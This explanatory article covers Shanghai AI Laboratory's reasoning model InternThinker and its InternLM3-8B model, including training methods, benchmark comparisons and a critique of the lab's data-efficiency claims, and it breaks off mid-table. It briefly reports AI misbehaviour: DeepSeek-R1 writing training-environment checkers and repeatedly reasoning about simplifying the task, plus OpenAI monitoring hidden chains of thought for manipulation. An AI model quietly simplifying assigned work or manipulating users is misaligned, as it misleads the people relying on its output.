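# InternThinker and InternLM3: reasoning models from Shanghai AI Laboratory

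## Shanghai AI Laboratory and the race to build reasoning models

InternThinker and InternLM3-8B-Instruct are large language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China. The laboratory opened InternThinker for public trial on 25 November 2024 and released InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download, on 15 January 2025. Both were among the early Chinese responses to o1-preview, a model from the American company OpenAI. In September 2024, o1-preview had shown that a language model does much better on hard problems if it works through them at length before answering. InternThinker was a separate model for this kind of long reasoning, while InternLM3 combined it with ordinary chat in one small model. The laboratory said it trained InternLM3 on less than a quarter of the usual amount of data.

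### The laboratory and its earlier models

Gong Zheng, then Shanghai's acting mayor, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020 at the close of the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (China Daily, 2020). *Profile*, by the Berlin China think tank MERICS, places it among the country's "New R&D Institutes", research bodies with state backing but looser rules on hiring and management than an ordinary government institute. Such laboratories are among the front-runners in China's AI development, according to MERICS, whereas large companies drive AI development in the United States. It is unclear how much the state pays for the Shanghai laboratory. LabIndex's *Shanghai AI Lab*, an entry in an unofficial online index, puts the annual budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan (about $700 million to $1.1 billion) but gives no source, so the estimate deserves little weight. It also lists Shanghai Jiao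 Tong University, Fudan University and the AI company SenseTime as founding partners.

Tang Xiao'ou, a co-founder of SenseTime, was the first director and held the post when the laboratory set up a joint institute with the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2021). Zhou Bowen took over in 2024 after Tang's death, according to LabIndex's *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)*. Zhou had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then ran AI research at the retailer JD.com. His Tsinghua University faculty page, *Bowen Zhou*, dates his appointment as director to 1 April 2024, while MERICS gives July, perhaps because he delivered his inaugural speech then. In the speech, he called for more investment in safety research and described AI safety as a global public good. The laboratory also publishes safety benchmarks, and *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American policy institute IAPS,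 lists it among the most promising Chinese partners for the US and British AI safety institutes.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and developers count training data in the same unit. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts; the "8B" in InternLM3-8B-Instruct stands for 8 billion parameters. The first and most expensive stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *InternLM2 Technical Report* that web pages in English and Chinese made up about 86 per cent of their text data by size, and books and technical literature made up the rest. Post-training covers the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions, converse or reason. It usually starts with sample answers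 for the model to imitate and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data. Whoever runs a model can also steer it without retraining by putting standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, publishes a system prompt for InternLM3 that gives the model's name and maker and describes it as helpful, honest and harmless.

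InternLM is the laboratory's family of open, general-purpose text models. The InternLM team's code repository lists a 20-billion-parameter model in September 2023, InternLM2 on 17 January 2024 and InternLM2.5 on 3 July 2024. InternLM2 came in sizes from 1.8 to 20 billion parameters and could find a planted sentence in a text of 200,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues, who included researchers from SenseTime, Fudan and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, described its data and training at length. InternLM2.5 extended the limit to a million tokens and improved most visibly in mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter chat version scored 60.1, against 48.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2 and 27.9 for Meta's Llama 3 at similar sizes. The team obtained these scores with OpenCompass, the laboratory's own evaluation toolkit.

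### What o1-preview showed, and what OpenAI kept back

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Researchers had known for some time that asking for one often helps. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought, so that it uses more computation on harder problems. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024 and reported its results in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

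OpenAI's o1 models were much better at mathematics than its earlier model GPT-4o. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved about 9 per cent of the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. o1-preview solved 45 per cent, and the full o1, which the public could not yet use, solved 74 per cent. o1-preview's score rose to 57 per cent when it answered each problem 64 times and its most common answer was used. On the MATH benchmark, o1-preview scored 85.5 per cent and GPT-4o scored 60.3 per cent.

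Two plots mattered more to other developers than any single score. One showed o1's accuracy on AIME against the computation OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it against the computation the model used to think during the test. Accuracy rose in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so the gains required large increases in computation. Still, the plots showed a way to improve models other than making them larger or pre-training them on more text. They were for the full o1, and nobody outside OpenAI could check them on o1-preview. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks, an early sign that long deliberation might be a poor default for everyday chat.

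OpenAI disclosed very little about its method. It said it had used "large-scale reinforcement learning" and described the training as data-efficient, but did not say which problems it had trained on, how it had graded the model's attempts or how large the model was. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but otherwise showed users only a summary that the model generated. Its stated reasons for hiding the full chains included user experience, "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor the unaltered chain for signs of behavior such as manipulation.

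The competitive reason was the one that affected rivals. A common way to pass a skill from one model to another is to collect many outputs from the stronger model and train the weaker one to imitate them. Summaries are of little use for this because they leave out the false starts and corrections that a reasoning model has to learn. Other laboratories knew that the approach worked and roughly what its main ingredient was, but they still had to find their own supply of good long chains of thought and their own way to grade them.

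### Six Chinese releases in two months

| Date | Model | Developer | Weights at release | Technical report at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | No, promised for later | No |
| 25 November 2024 | InternThinker | Shanghai AI Laboratory | None announced | None announced |
| By 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen team, Alibaba | Yes | No, a blog post |
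| 15 January 2025 | InternLM3-8B-Instruct | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | None of its own |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | Yes |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | No | Yes |

DeepSeek's preview appeared ten weeks after OpenAI's. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, and that its AIME scores rose steadily as it thought for longer, which reproduced one of OpenAI's two curves. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users see the whole chain of thought. Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* noted that the company shared no model card or detailed account of the training. DeepSeek also capped use at 50 messages a day, which made it hard for outsiders to collect the model's reasoning in bulk.

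InternThinker followed five days later. Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai daily whose reporter tried it on school mathematics, described the model as explicitly choosing its thinking steps. The article mentioned a public trial but no downloadable weights or paper. *Intern Large Models*, the laboratory's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, does not include InternThinker in its list of model families. Outsiders therefore know how it works mostly from the laboratory's own description.

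QwQ was the first of the six that people could run on their own machines. In *QwQ* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison describes running it on 27 November after a 20-gigabyte download. Its licence permits free reuse. The model gave a long but correct answer when counting the letters in a word. When he asked in English for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it replied in Chinese and wrote for 227 seconds before producing the picture. Alibaba published a blog post with the model but no research paper, according to ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024).

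The laboratory's second entry, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, was also open. The InternLM team's documentation dates its release to 15 January 2025 and describes two modes of answering, a normal mode and a "deep thinking" mode that uses a long chain of thought. The technical report link on the InternLM model card leads to the 2024 InternLM2 paper by Cai and colleagues, which predates the new model. The claim that 4 trillion tokens of training data had been enough therefore came without a paper to explain it.

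Five days later, two companies published fuller accounts of how to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper that gives a close look at the training, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On the same day, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published a technical report for Kimi k1.5 but did not release the weights. InternThinker and InternLM3 both came out before R1, so neither can have copied its published training method. Readers can learn far more about training a reasoning model from R1's paper than from anything the laboratory published with its two models.

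### Generalist-specialist fusion

Before o1-preview appeared, the laboratory already had a name for its own approach, "generalist-specialist fusion" (通专融合). On 4 July 2024 Zhou told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that this was the way to artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Zheng (2024) reported his argument in *专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径* for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Large language models can attempt almost any task, but they gain expertise slowly and need large amounts of energy and data to do so. Zhou wanted to improve generality and expertise at the same time.

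*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024), which he wrote with two Tsinghua colleagues the same month, is more exact. It sets as the target a system that outperforms 90 per cent of human experts in at least one task and does no worse than an unskilled person across a wide range of others. The system would then extend its expertise to about a fifth of everyday tasks, and later to nine tenths. The plan borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They proposed that developers strengthen each, get the two to work together, and then let both improve through new tasks and feedback. To strengthen slow thinking, they favoured scaling up search, which means having the model generate many candidate steps or answers and rewarding the good ones.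 They observed that most such work had been limited to mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Their approach broadly resembles what OpenAI announced two months later, though theirs is a position paper and contains no experiment.

There was also a practical motive. Ouyang Wanli, a leading scientist at the laboratory, told Xinmin Evening News (2024) in July that competing to build ever larger general models would become a contest over chips and other resources, which would not favour China. He thought it better to strengthen a good general model in selected fields. Using illustrative scores, he said that a base model worth 80 points could reach 120 or even 200 in a specialist field.

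Both models were introduced to the public with this phrase, but its meaning varied. Xinmin's headline for InternThinker linked fusion to a search for "high-density" supervision data, training examples that carry more guidance than a bare answer. In ModelScope's account of InternLM3, which closely follows the laboratory's announcement, fusion is partly a way to make training data, in which a general model helps refine the method and specialised models produce the data. The same account later uses the term for combining deep thinking and everyday chat in a single model.

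## InternThinker: a model that chooses its thinking steps

OpenAI had shown that long chains of thought work, but not how to teach a model to write good ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory based its approach on metacognition, the psychological term for monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking. According to Xinmin Evening News on 27 November 2024, the laboratory argued that people learn to solve hard problems by picking up ways of thinking, rather than by memorising isolated facts from a huge number of examples. They recall what they know, study why correct solutions work, and review wrong ones to fix them.

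### Meta-actions

The researchers turned this idea into a set of named thinking steps, or meta-actions. Xinmin's examples are understanding the problem, recalling knowledge, planning, executing, reflecting and summarising, and there may be others. Given a hard problem, InternThinker picks a meta-action, writes out the thinking for that step, and then picks the next. The order is not fixed, so the model can return to planning if a calculation fails.

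An ordinary chain of thought also contains planning and checking, but the boundaries between them aren't marked. Marking the steps lets training target them. The laboratory used some of its training tasks to reinforce useful combinations of meta-actions, and said that this made learning much more efficient. This is plausible, because a long solution may contain thousands of tokens but only a dozen or so changes of step, and it should be easier to learn which sequences of steps tend to succeed than which sequences of words do. The laboratory also credited the flexible use of meta-actions for the model's ability to use extra thinking time on harder tasks. It gave no figures for either effect, and no comparison with the same model trained without meta-actions.

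The laboratory said that it had synthesised training data on a large scale and that the model could handle mathematics, code and puzzles. It did not disclose the model's size, its base model, the amount of data or the rule for rewarding attempts. The reward rule is the most serious gap because it would show how far the researchers' own views about good thinking shaped the result. Those views would have shaped it if a grader scored the steps, whereas the model would have found the useful combinations of steps by trial and error if the reward depended only on the final answer.

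### A reporter's trials

Xinmin's reporter gave InternThinker three school mathematics problems and a number puzzle. The model solved one of the problems, on the mean and variance of a sample, but the article does not describe how. It describes the other trials in more detail.

The most recent problem came from a national high-school competition held that September. A pyramid has a triangular base ABC, and its edge PA is perpendicular to the base. Given AB = 1, BP = 2, BC = 3 and CP = 4, what is its volume? InternThinker first recalled Pythagoras's theorem and the formulas for the area of a triangle and the volume of a pyramid. It then worked out PA, AC, the area of the base and the volume, and checked each result before going on. Xinmin does not print the numbers, but the route is sound:

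- Triangle PAB has a right angle at A, so PA = √(2² − 1²) = √3.
- Triangle PAC also has a right angle at A, so AC = √(4² − 3) = √13.
- By the cosine rule, cos B = (1² + 3² − 13) / (2 × 1 × 3) = −1/2, so angle B is 120°.
- The base has area ½ × 1 × 3 × sin 120° = 3√3/4, and the volume is ⅓ × 3√3/4 × √3 = 3/4.

The puzzle was to make 10 from 79, 84, 96, 13 and 68 with basic arithmetic, using each number once. One solution is 96 − 84 + 79 − 68 − 13. There are 32 ways to put a plus or a minus before each of the five numbers, and only this one gives 10, so a solver should expect to fail a few times. InternThinker tried one approach, found that it did not work and switched to another. The reflecting step should produce this behavior, but Xinmin does not say whether the model ever reached 10.

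The remaining mathematics problem, from Shanghai's 2023 university entrance exam, shows how little a trial like this can establish. A park is building a ramp that rises 4 metres at an angle θ. A visitor uses 1.025 − cos θ units of energy for each metre walked. Which angle makes the total smallest? The ramp is 4/sin θ metres long, so the total is

E = 4(1.025 − cos θ) / sin θ.

Its derivative is 4(1 − 1.025 cos θ) / sin² θ, which is zero when cos θ = 1/1.025 = 40/41. The best angle is therefore about 12.7°, and the climb takes 0.9 units of energy.

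According to Xinmin, InternThinker set up the same function, differentiated it, solved the equation cot θ = 0.025 and gave the correct answer. But that equation doesn't lead to the correct answer. It gives an angle of about 88.6°, an almost vertical ramp that takes about 4 units of energy, more than four times the minimum. The article doesn't show whether the reporter miscopied the equation or the model wrote a wrong step and still gave the right answer. The second would be more worrying, because the exam was more than a year old and the answer could have been in the model's training data.

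### The claim to have beaten o1-preview

Xinmin did not compare InternThinker with any rival, but in January 2025 ModelScope mentioned in passing, in its account of InternLM3, that InternThinker had surpassed o1-preview on mathematics competition benchmarks. ModelScope named no benchmark and gave no score, and the laboratory does not appear to have published any scores for the November model, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

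A later paper makes it more believable. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a geometry system on a model they call InternThinker-32B. For that model, they cite *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (Lyu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a February paper from the laboratory in which the models are called OREAL. OREAL-32B starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and learns from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Lyu and colleagues report that it scored 95.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, against 85.5 for o1-preview. On the 2024 AIME, OREAL-32B scored 60.0 per cent and o1-preview 44.6, a lead of only about five problems out of 30.

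By February 2025, the laboratory had a model that beat o1-preview on two well-known mathematics tests, but it is unknown whether the November model was an earlier version of it. The citation is the only link between the two names, and Lyu and colleagues describe a training method that does not depend on meta-actions. The model samples many solutions to each problem and learns to imitate the correct ones, while training adjusts the penalty for wrong ones to keep the two signals in balance. Marking a long solution only right or wrong gives little guidance, so a second model estimates which tokens mattered most to the outcome.

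No weights seem to have been released under the name InternThinker, but the code repository *OREAL* offers 7- and 32-billion-parameter models under a permissive licence, along with the versions from before reinforcement learning and the training problems. If the citation linking the two is exact, a later version of InternThinker has been public under another name since those models were released.

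### Go and the training environments

On 23 May 2025 the laboratory announced a version of InternThinker that played Go. Earlier Go programs such as AlphaGo output moves and winning probabilities without giving reasons. According to the announcement, posted on a forum as *Go AI Is No Longer a "Black Box"* (AILab, 2025), the new version reached professional strength and could explain its moves in ordinary language.

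The post's example is move 78 of the fourth game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, the surprise move that won Lee the game. InternThinker called it "quite tricky", said that it restored control of the centre, and recommended a reply. This is weak evidence because the move is among the most discussed in the history of Go, and a model could have learned its reputation from commentaries. AILab gives no match results, rating or opponents to support the claim of professional strength. Explaining moves in words also does not by itself make a model's choices transparent, because a fluent explanation may not give the real reason the model prefers a move.

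AILab credited the progress to InternBootcamp, a collection of more than 1,000 practice environments. *InternBootcamp* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), published that August, gives the details. Each environment is a small program that can generate any number of problems at a chosen difficulty and check the answers. One produces puzzles like the reporter's. Its example asks for 28 from 8, 43, 65 and 77, and the checker accepts 77 / (65 − 43) × 8. With these checks, the developers don't have to pay people to write answers or rely on a second model as grader, which a convincing wrong answer can fool.

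The checkers also have faults. The team wrote about 100 environments by hand and had DeepSeek-R1 write most of the others. In 221 of 228 first attempts, R1's reasoning contained phrases about simplifying the task. The researchers sent the programs back for revision and then had a language model try the resulting problems. They discarded any environment on which the model scored below 3 per cent, which suggests a broken checker, or above 85 per cent, which suggests a trivial task. Of the remaining environments they inspected by hand, 19 per cent were still wrong and 11 per cent were too simple. After further filtering, they kept 704 for their main experiments.

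Li and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8, 32, 128 or 512 kinds of task, and those trained on more kinds did better on a test drawn from 118 hand-written environments. The model could not learn three of the kinds when trained on each alone, but it began to learn them after about 300 training steps on the mixture of 512.

The gains did not carry over as easily to other tests. Reinforcement learning alone raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 24.4 to 46.9 on the team's own test, but only from 42.3 to 43.0 on average across nine outside benchmarks. Training the model to imitate long solutions instead, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1, raised the outside average to 53.2, and adding reinforcement learning afterward raised it to 61.8. The environments seem to help most when a model has already learned to reason at length.

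None of these experiments used InternThinker, so they do not confirm the Go claim. They help in judging another claim from the announcement, that InternThinker had a higher average score on several dozen tasks than OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AILab does not list the tasks or the scores. If the tasks resembled the training environments, a higher average would be unsurprising, because the Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained in both ways scored 59.5 on their own test, against 51.0 for an updated DeepSeek-R1 without such practice.

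### InternGeometry

InternGeometry, which Zhao and colleagues built for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, is the best-documented system to continue the InternThinker name. Hard geometry proofs often depend on an extra point or line that the problem does not mention, called an auxiliary construction. There are endless candidates and few clues about which will help. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 uses specialised models to suggest constructions and a symbolic engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry, to deduce what follows from each.

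InternGeometry uses a general reasoning model instead of a specialist one. At each turn, the model reasons in ordinary language and then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate claim. The engine tests that step and returns the result. One attempt can last 200 turns, and the system compresses the earlier ones into a short record so that the model can keep track of them. Like InternThinker with its meta-actions, the model explicitly chooses what to do next, but here an outside program judges whether the step worked.

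In the added training, the model first imitated 7,000 worked examples, then practised by reinforcement learning on 6,000 synthetic problems. It earned a reward for a step only if the whole proof succeeded and the step was useful. The system made problems harder when the average reward rose above one half and easier when it fell below. The target is one half because the model learns from differences between its attempts. If it succeeds with probability p, the average size of the training signal is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed and largest at p = ½.

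InternGeometry solved 44 of 50 problems, against 42 for AlphaGeometry2 and 43 for ByteDance's SeedGeometry. The test covers 45 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, which Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, translated into 50 formal ones. InternGeometry had 256 attempts at each and needed only one to succeed. That is less generous than it sounds, because the engine checks every proof and nobody has to pick out the right attempt. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system or changed its training to see what each contributed:

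| Version of InternGeometry | Solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 44 |
| Imitation stage only | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems only | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems only | 24 |
| Same problems, but not in order of difficulty | 38 |
| No intermediate claims | 35 |
| No intermediate claims and no long thinking | 23 |
| No compression of earlier turns | 20 |
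| No filter against repeated or faulty actions | 38 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the score from 22 to 44. In the one comparison that isolates long thinking, the ability InternThinker was built for, it raised the number of problems solved from 23 to 35. This gain doesn't measure the base model's contribution, because the imitation stage also taught long thinking. The paper gives no score for InternThinker-32B before the added training, for the engine alone, or for a different 32-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. InternThinker-32B also helped indirectly, since the team used a fine-tuned copy to translate ordinary problems into the formal language.

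InternGeometry's engine may explain part of its lead over AlphaGeometry2. Zhao and colleagues started from an open-source engine, added theorems, and enabled it to handle diagrams in which several conditions must hold at once. InternGeometry solved every problem AlphaGeometry2 did, plus two more, from 2018 and 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues had attributed AlphaGeometry2's failure on both to advanced techniques missing from its engine. On the 2018 problem, though, the model also contributed by finding a construction that needed only basic theorems and the comparison of angles, while most human solvers had used more advanced methods.

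Zhao and colleagues stress that InternGeometry's 13,000 training examples are 0.004 per cent of the 300 million used for AlphaGeometry2. But the examples differ, and many of InternGeometry's are long records of work with the engine. InternGeometry's added training used 1.9 billion tokens, against as many as 1 trillion for AlphaGeometry2, or about 0.2 per cent. Neither percentage includes InternThinker-32B's earlier training. InternThinker-32B is also ten times the size of AlphaGeometry2's 3.3-billion-parameter model and writes about 90,000 tokens per attempt, so the saving in training data is partly offset by more computation when the system is used.

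## InternLM3's claim to need only 4 trillion tokens

According to ModelScope, Shanghai AI Laboratory said that the way it refined InternLM3's pre-training data made 4 trillion tokens as effective as the 18 trillion used to train mainstream open models. The InternLM team said this cut training costs by more than 75 per cent compared with other models of similar size.

Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. The 4 trillion claimed for InternLM3 is far less than either, but more than the 2.0 to 2.6 trillion that Cai and colleagues reported for pre-training the laboratory's earlier InternLM2.

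### Cleaning text and writing more of it

The laboratory began by dividing its text into ten million or more subject areas. 4 trillion tokens would average at most 400,000 per subject area, roughly the length of three novels. Dividing text this finely is useful because cleaning rules rarely suit every kind of text. For example, a rule that deletes short, repetitive lines may clean up a news site but ruin poetry or computer code.

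Writing separate rules for so many domains by hand would be impractical, so the laboratory used agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps. According to ModelScope, the agents checked the quality of the data, reviewed the cases that had gone wrong and adapted the processing to each domain.

The other half of the method was to generate new text by generalist-specialist fusion. The researchers trained the specialised models on selected data, mined ordinary text for raw material and used a form of tree search, in which a model drafts several continuations and extends the promising ones. The laboratory then checked the results against several quality criteria, which ModelScope does not list.

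Better data might reduce the number of tokens a model needs, because much of the web is repetitive and a model probably learns more from a worked explanation than from another copy of an advertisement. But synthetic text also carries knowledge from the model that generated it. If that model had been trained on 18 trillion tokens, InternLM3 would have benefited from them indirectly, and the 4 trillion figure would understate the data that contributed to it. The laboratory has not named the generating models or said how much of the training data is synthetic.

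Shanghai AI Laboratory hasn't published the data or the filters, and the InternLM model card cites only the InternLM2 report, so nobody outside the laboratory can repeat the training. The laboratory also released only the instruct version, so outsiders can't examine the model before post-training.

### How much computation it saved

A standard estimate of the computation needed for pre-training is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

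The "8B" in InternLM3's name is rounded down. The two weight files that InternLM published total 17.6 gigabytes, which at the usual two bytes per parameter means about 8.8 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Saved by InternLM3 at 8 billion | Saved by InternLM3 at 8.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, rounded size | 8 billion | 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | – | – |
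| InternLM3, size from files | 8.8 billion | 4 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 18 trillion | 8.2 × 10²³ | 77% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 73% | 71% |

"More than 75 per cent" is therefore true only against Qwen2.5, and only with the rounded size. The laboratory may have compared just the token counts, since 4 trillion is 78 per cent less than 18 trillion. The error is small, and "about three quarters" would have been fair. However, because InternLM3 is larger than Qwen2.5-7B, it needs about 16 per cent more computation for every token it reads or writes.

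More importantly, the formula leaves out the computation needed to prepare the data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would use 1.4 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens, two thirds of what InternLM3's pre-training took. Tree search multiplies this because it discards many of its drafts. Generating 4.4 trillion tokens, including discarded drafts, would cancel InternLM3's entire saving in computation relative to Qwen2.5.

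These sizes are hypothetical, and the real cost could be far lower. A laboratory can also reuse good data for later models, which spreads the cost. Alibaba also used language models to filter and write training data for Qwen2.5, so a full comparison would include the cost of preparing data for both models. The laboratory has shown a saving of about three quarters on the final training run, but not on the total cost of making the model.

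### Scores outside mathematics

Whether 4 trillion tokens did the work of 18 trillion depends on how good the model was. InternLM's model card compares it with two open models and with GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI. The card's two mathematics scores come from the deep thinking mode; these are the others:

| Test | What the model has to do | InternLM3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
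|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Chinese multiple-choice exams | 83.1 | 75.8 | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| MMLU | English multiple-choice exams | 76.6 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 82.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 57.6 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 64.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 37.4 | 33.3 | 24.2 | 42.9 |
| DROP | Reading passages and reasoning about numbers | 83.1 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| HellaSwag | Picking the sensible end to a passage | 91.2 | 85.3 | 76.7 | 89.5 |
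| KOR-Bench | Reasoning from newly invented rules | 56.4 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming contest problems | 17.8 | 16.8 | 12.9 | 21.8 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 82.3 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 86.6 |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions | 79.3 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| RULER | Using information in long texts | 87.9 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Chat, judged against another model | 51.1 | 30.3 | 25.0 | 50.7 |
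| WildBench | Answering real users' requests | 33.1 | 23.3 | 1.5 | 40.3 |
| MT-Bench-101 | Longer conversations, scored 1 to 10 | 8.59 | 8.49 | 8.37 | 8.87 |

Among the three open models, InternLM3 came first on 11 of the 14 tests. Qwen2.5 beat it on MMLU by 0.2 points and on HumanEval by 3.1, which is five problems out of 164. Llama 3.1 was 0.6 points ahead on RULER. Some of InternLM3's leads are just as small. It beat Qwen2.5 on GPQA-Diamond by 4.1 points, which is eight questions out of 198. ModelScope describes InternLM3 as very close to GPT-4o-mini, which is generous, because GPT-4o-mini was ahead on 11 of the 14 tests. Averaging the scores hides much of that gap because InternLM3 has a large lead on Chinese exams.

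InternLM3's biggest lead over Qwen2.5 was 20.8 points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat. But chat scores are weak evidence of what a model learned from its 4 trillion tokens, because they depend heavily on post-training, for which the laboratory built a set of several hundred thousand instruction examples. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are better evidence. The two models scored almost the same on them, as one would expect if 4 trillion refined tokens train a model as well as 18 trillion ordinary ones.

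However, none of the 14 tests in the table focuses on recalling obscure facts without a list of options to choose from. Training on less text should hurt this kind of recall most, because such facts may appear only a few times even in a huge collection. InternLM3 could match Qwen2.5 on exam questions and still recall less about minor historical figures or small towns.

The laboratory tested its own model and its rivals with its own software, OpenCompass. This is less of a concern because the code and settings are public. Alibaba's own scores for Qwen2.5 are also close to the laboratory's, at 56.3 on MMLU-Pro, 84.8 on HumanEval and 71.2 on IFEval, all within 0.6 points. Llama 3.1's score of only 1.5 on WildBench looks odd, because it was close to Qwen2.5 on the other two chat tests. A fault in the set-up could explain it.

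Agreement on the rivals' scores doesn't confirm InternLM3's own, and no outside group appears to have rerun the table. Nor does anyone seem to have published a test of InternLM3 for contamination, which occurs when the training data includes benchmark questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) uses a test that hides one option of a multiple-choice question and has the model fill it in. A model that reproduces the missing words was probably trained on the question. The test flagged Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model in InternLM's table, on MMLU and on a set of school science questions. If the 7-billion-parameter version has the same problem, Qwen2.5's tiny lead on MMLU means even less.

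The table contains hints both for and against contamination in InternLM3. HellaSwag dates from 2019, and its questions have circulated online for years. It is one of only three tests on which InternLM3 beat GPT-4o-mini, which could be a sign of contamination. But InternLM3 also led Qwen2.5 by 11.8 points on KOR-Bench, which appeared only three months before InternLM3 and uses invented rules so that memorised knowledge is of little use. Synthetic data can make contamination harder to detect, because a model that writes practice questions can produce close paraphrases of benchmark questions, and a test that looks for memorised wording may miss them.

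### Thinking density

The laboratory also measured the quality of its data, using what it called thinking density, or "Intelligence Quality per Token" (IQPT). *InternLM 3.0*, AIWalker's condensed version of the announcement, defines this as a model's average performance divided by the amount of its training data, and reports that InternLM3's value was over four times that of Llama 3.1. A second AIWalker summary, *How InternLM 3.0 Achieves High Performance*, gives the same definition but extends the comparison to leading open models of similar size.

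The scores on the model card roughly reproduce the result. Leaving out the mathematics and chat tests, InternLM3 averaged 68.4 on the other eleven, Llama 3.1 averaged 59.3 and Qwen2.5 averaged 64.3. The ratio between InternLM3 and Llama 3.1 is then

(68.4 / 59.3) × (15 / 4) = 1.15 × 3.75 ≈ 4.3.

Nearly all of this comes from the difference in token counts. If InternLM3 had only matched Llama 3.1's score, its thinking density would still have been 3.75 times as high.

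Dividing scores by the amount of training data can rank a worse model above a better one. Qwen2.5 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests, but its thinking density is lower, at 3.6 points per trillion tokens against 4.0, because Alibaba used more data. Random guessing on MMLU, which has four options per question, earns about 25 per cent, so a model that trained on only a billion tokens and learned nothing would get about 25,000 points per trillion tokens on that test, while InternLM3 gets 19.

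Dividing scores by the number of tokens penalises long training whatever the quality of the text, because scores have a ceiling and rise more slowly as training goes on. A copy of InternLM3 saved halfway through training, after 2 trillion tokens, would have a higher thinking density than the finished model if it averaged more than 34.2, half the final score, even though both would have learned from the same collection of text.

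Researchers at Tsinghua University avoid this problem with a similarly named measure, capability density. They estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a model's performance, then divide that by the model's actual parameter count. A useless model gets a low value, because a tiny reference model could match it. They found that the highest capability density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. The measure ignores training data, so it can rise simply because developers train small models on more text.

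The claim that 4 trillion tokens were as effective as 18 trillion has the same sensible form, with tokens in place of parameters, and implies a value of 4.5. To establish it, the laboratory would have to train the same model on different amounts of ordinary text and find how much is needed to match InternLM3. It does not appear to have published such an experiment. Comparing InternLM3 with Qwen2.5 is a poor substitute because the two models also differ in size, design and post-training.

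### Other models trained on less data

Other models also got good results from relatively little text, and some of their developers disclosed much more than Shanghai AI Laboratory did. The table uses the same formula for computation as before.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
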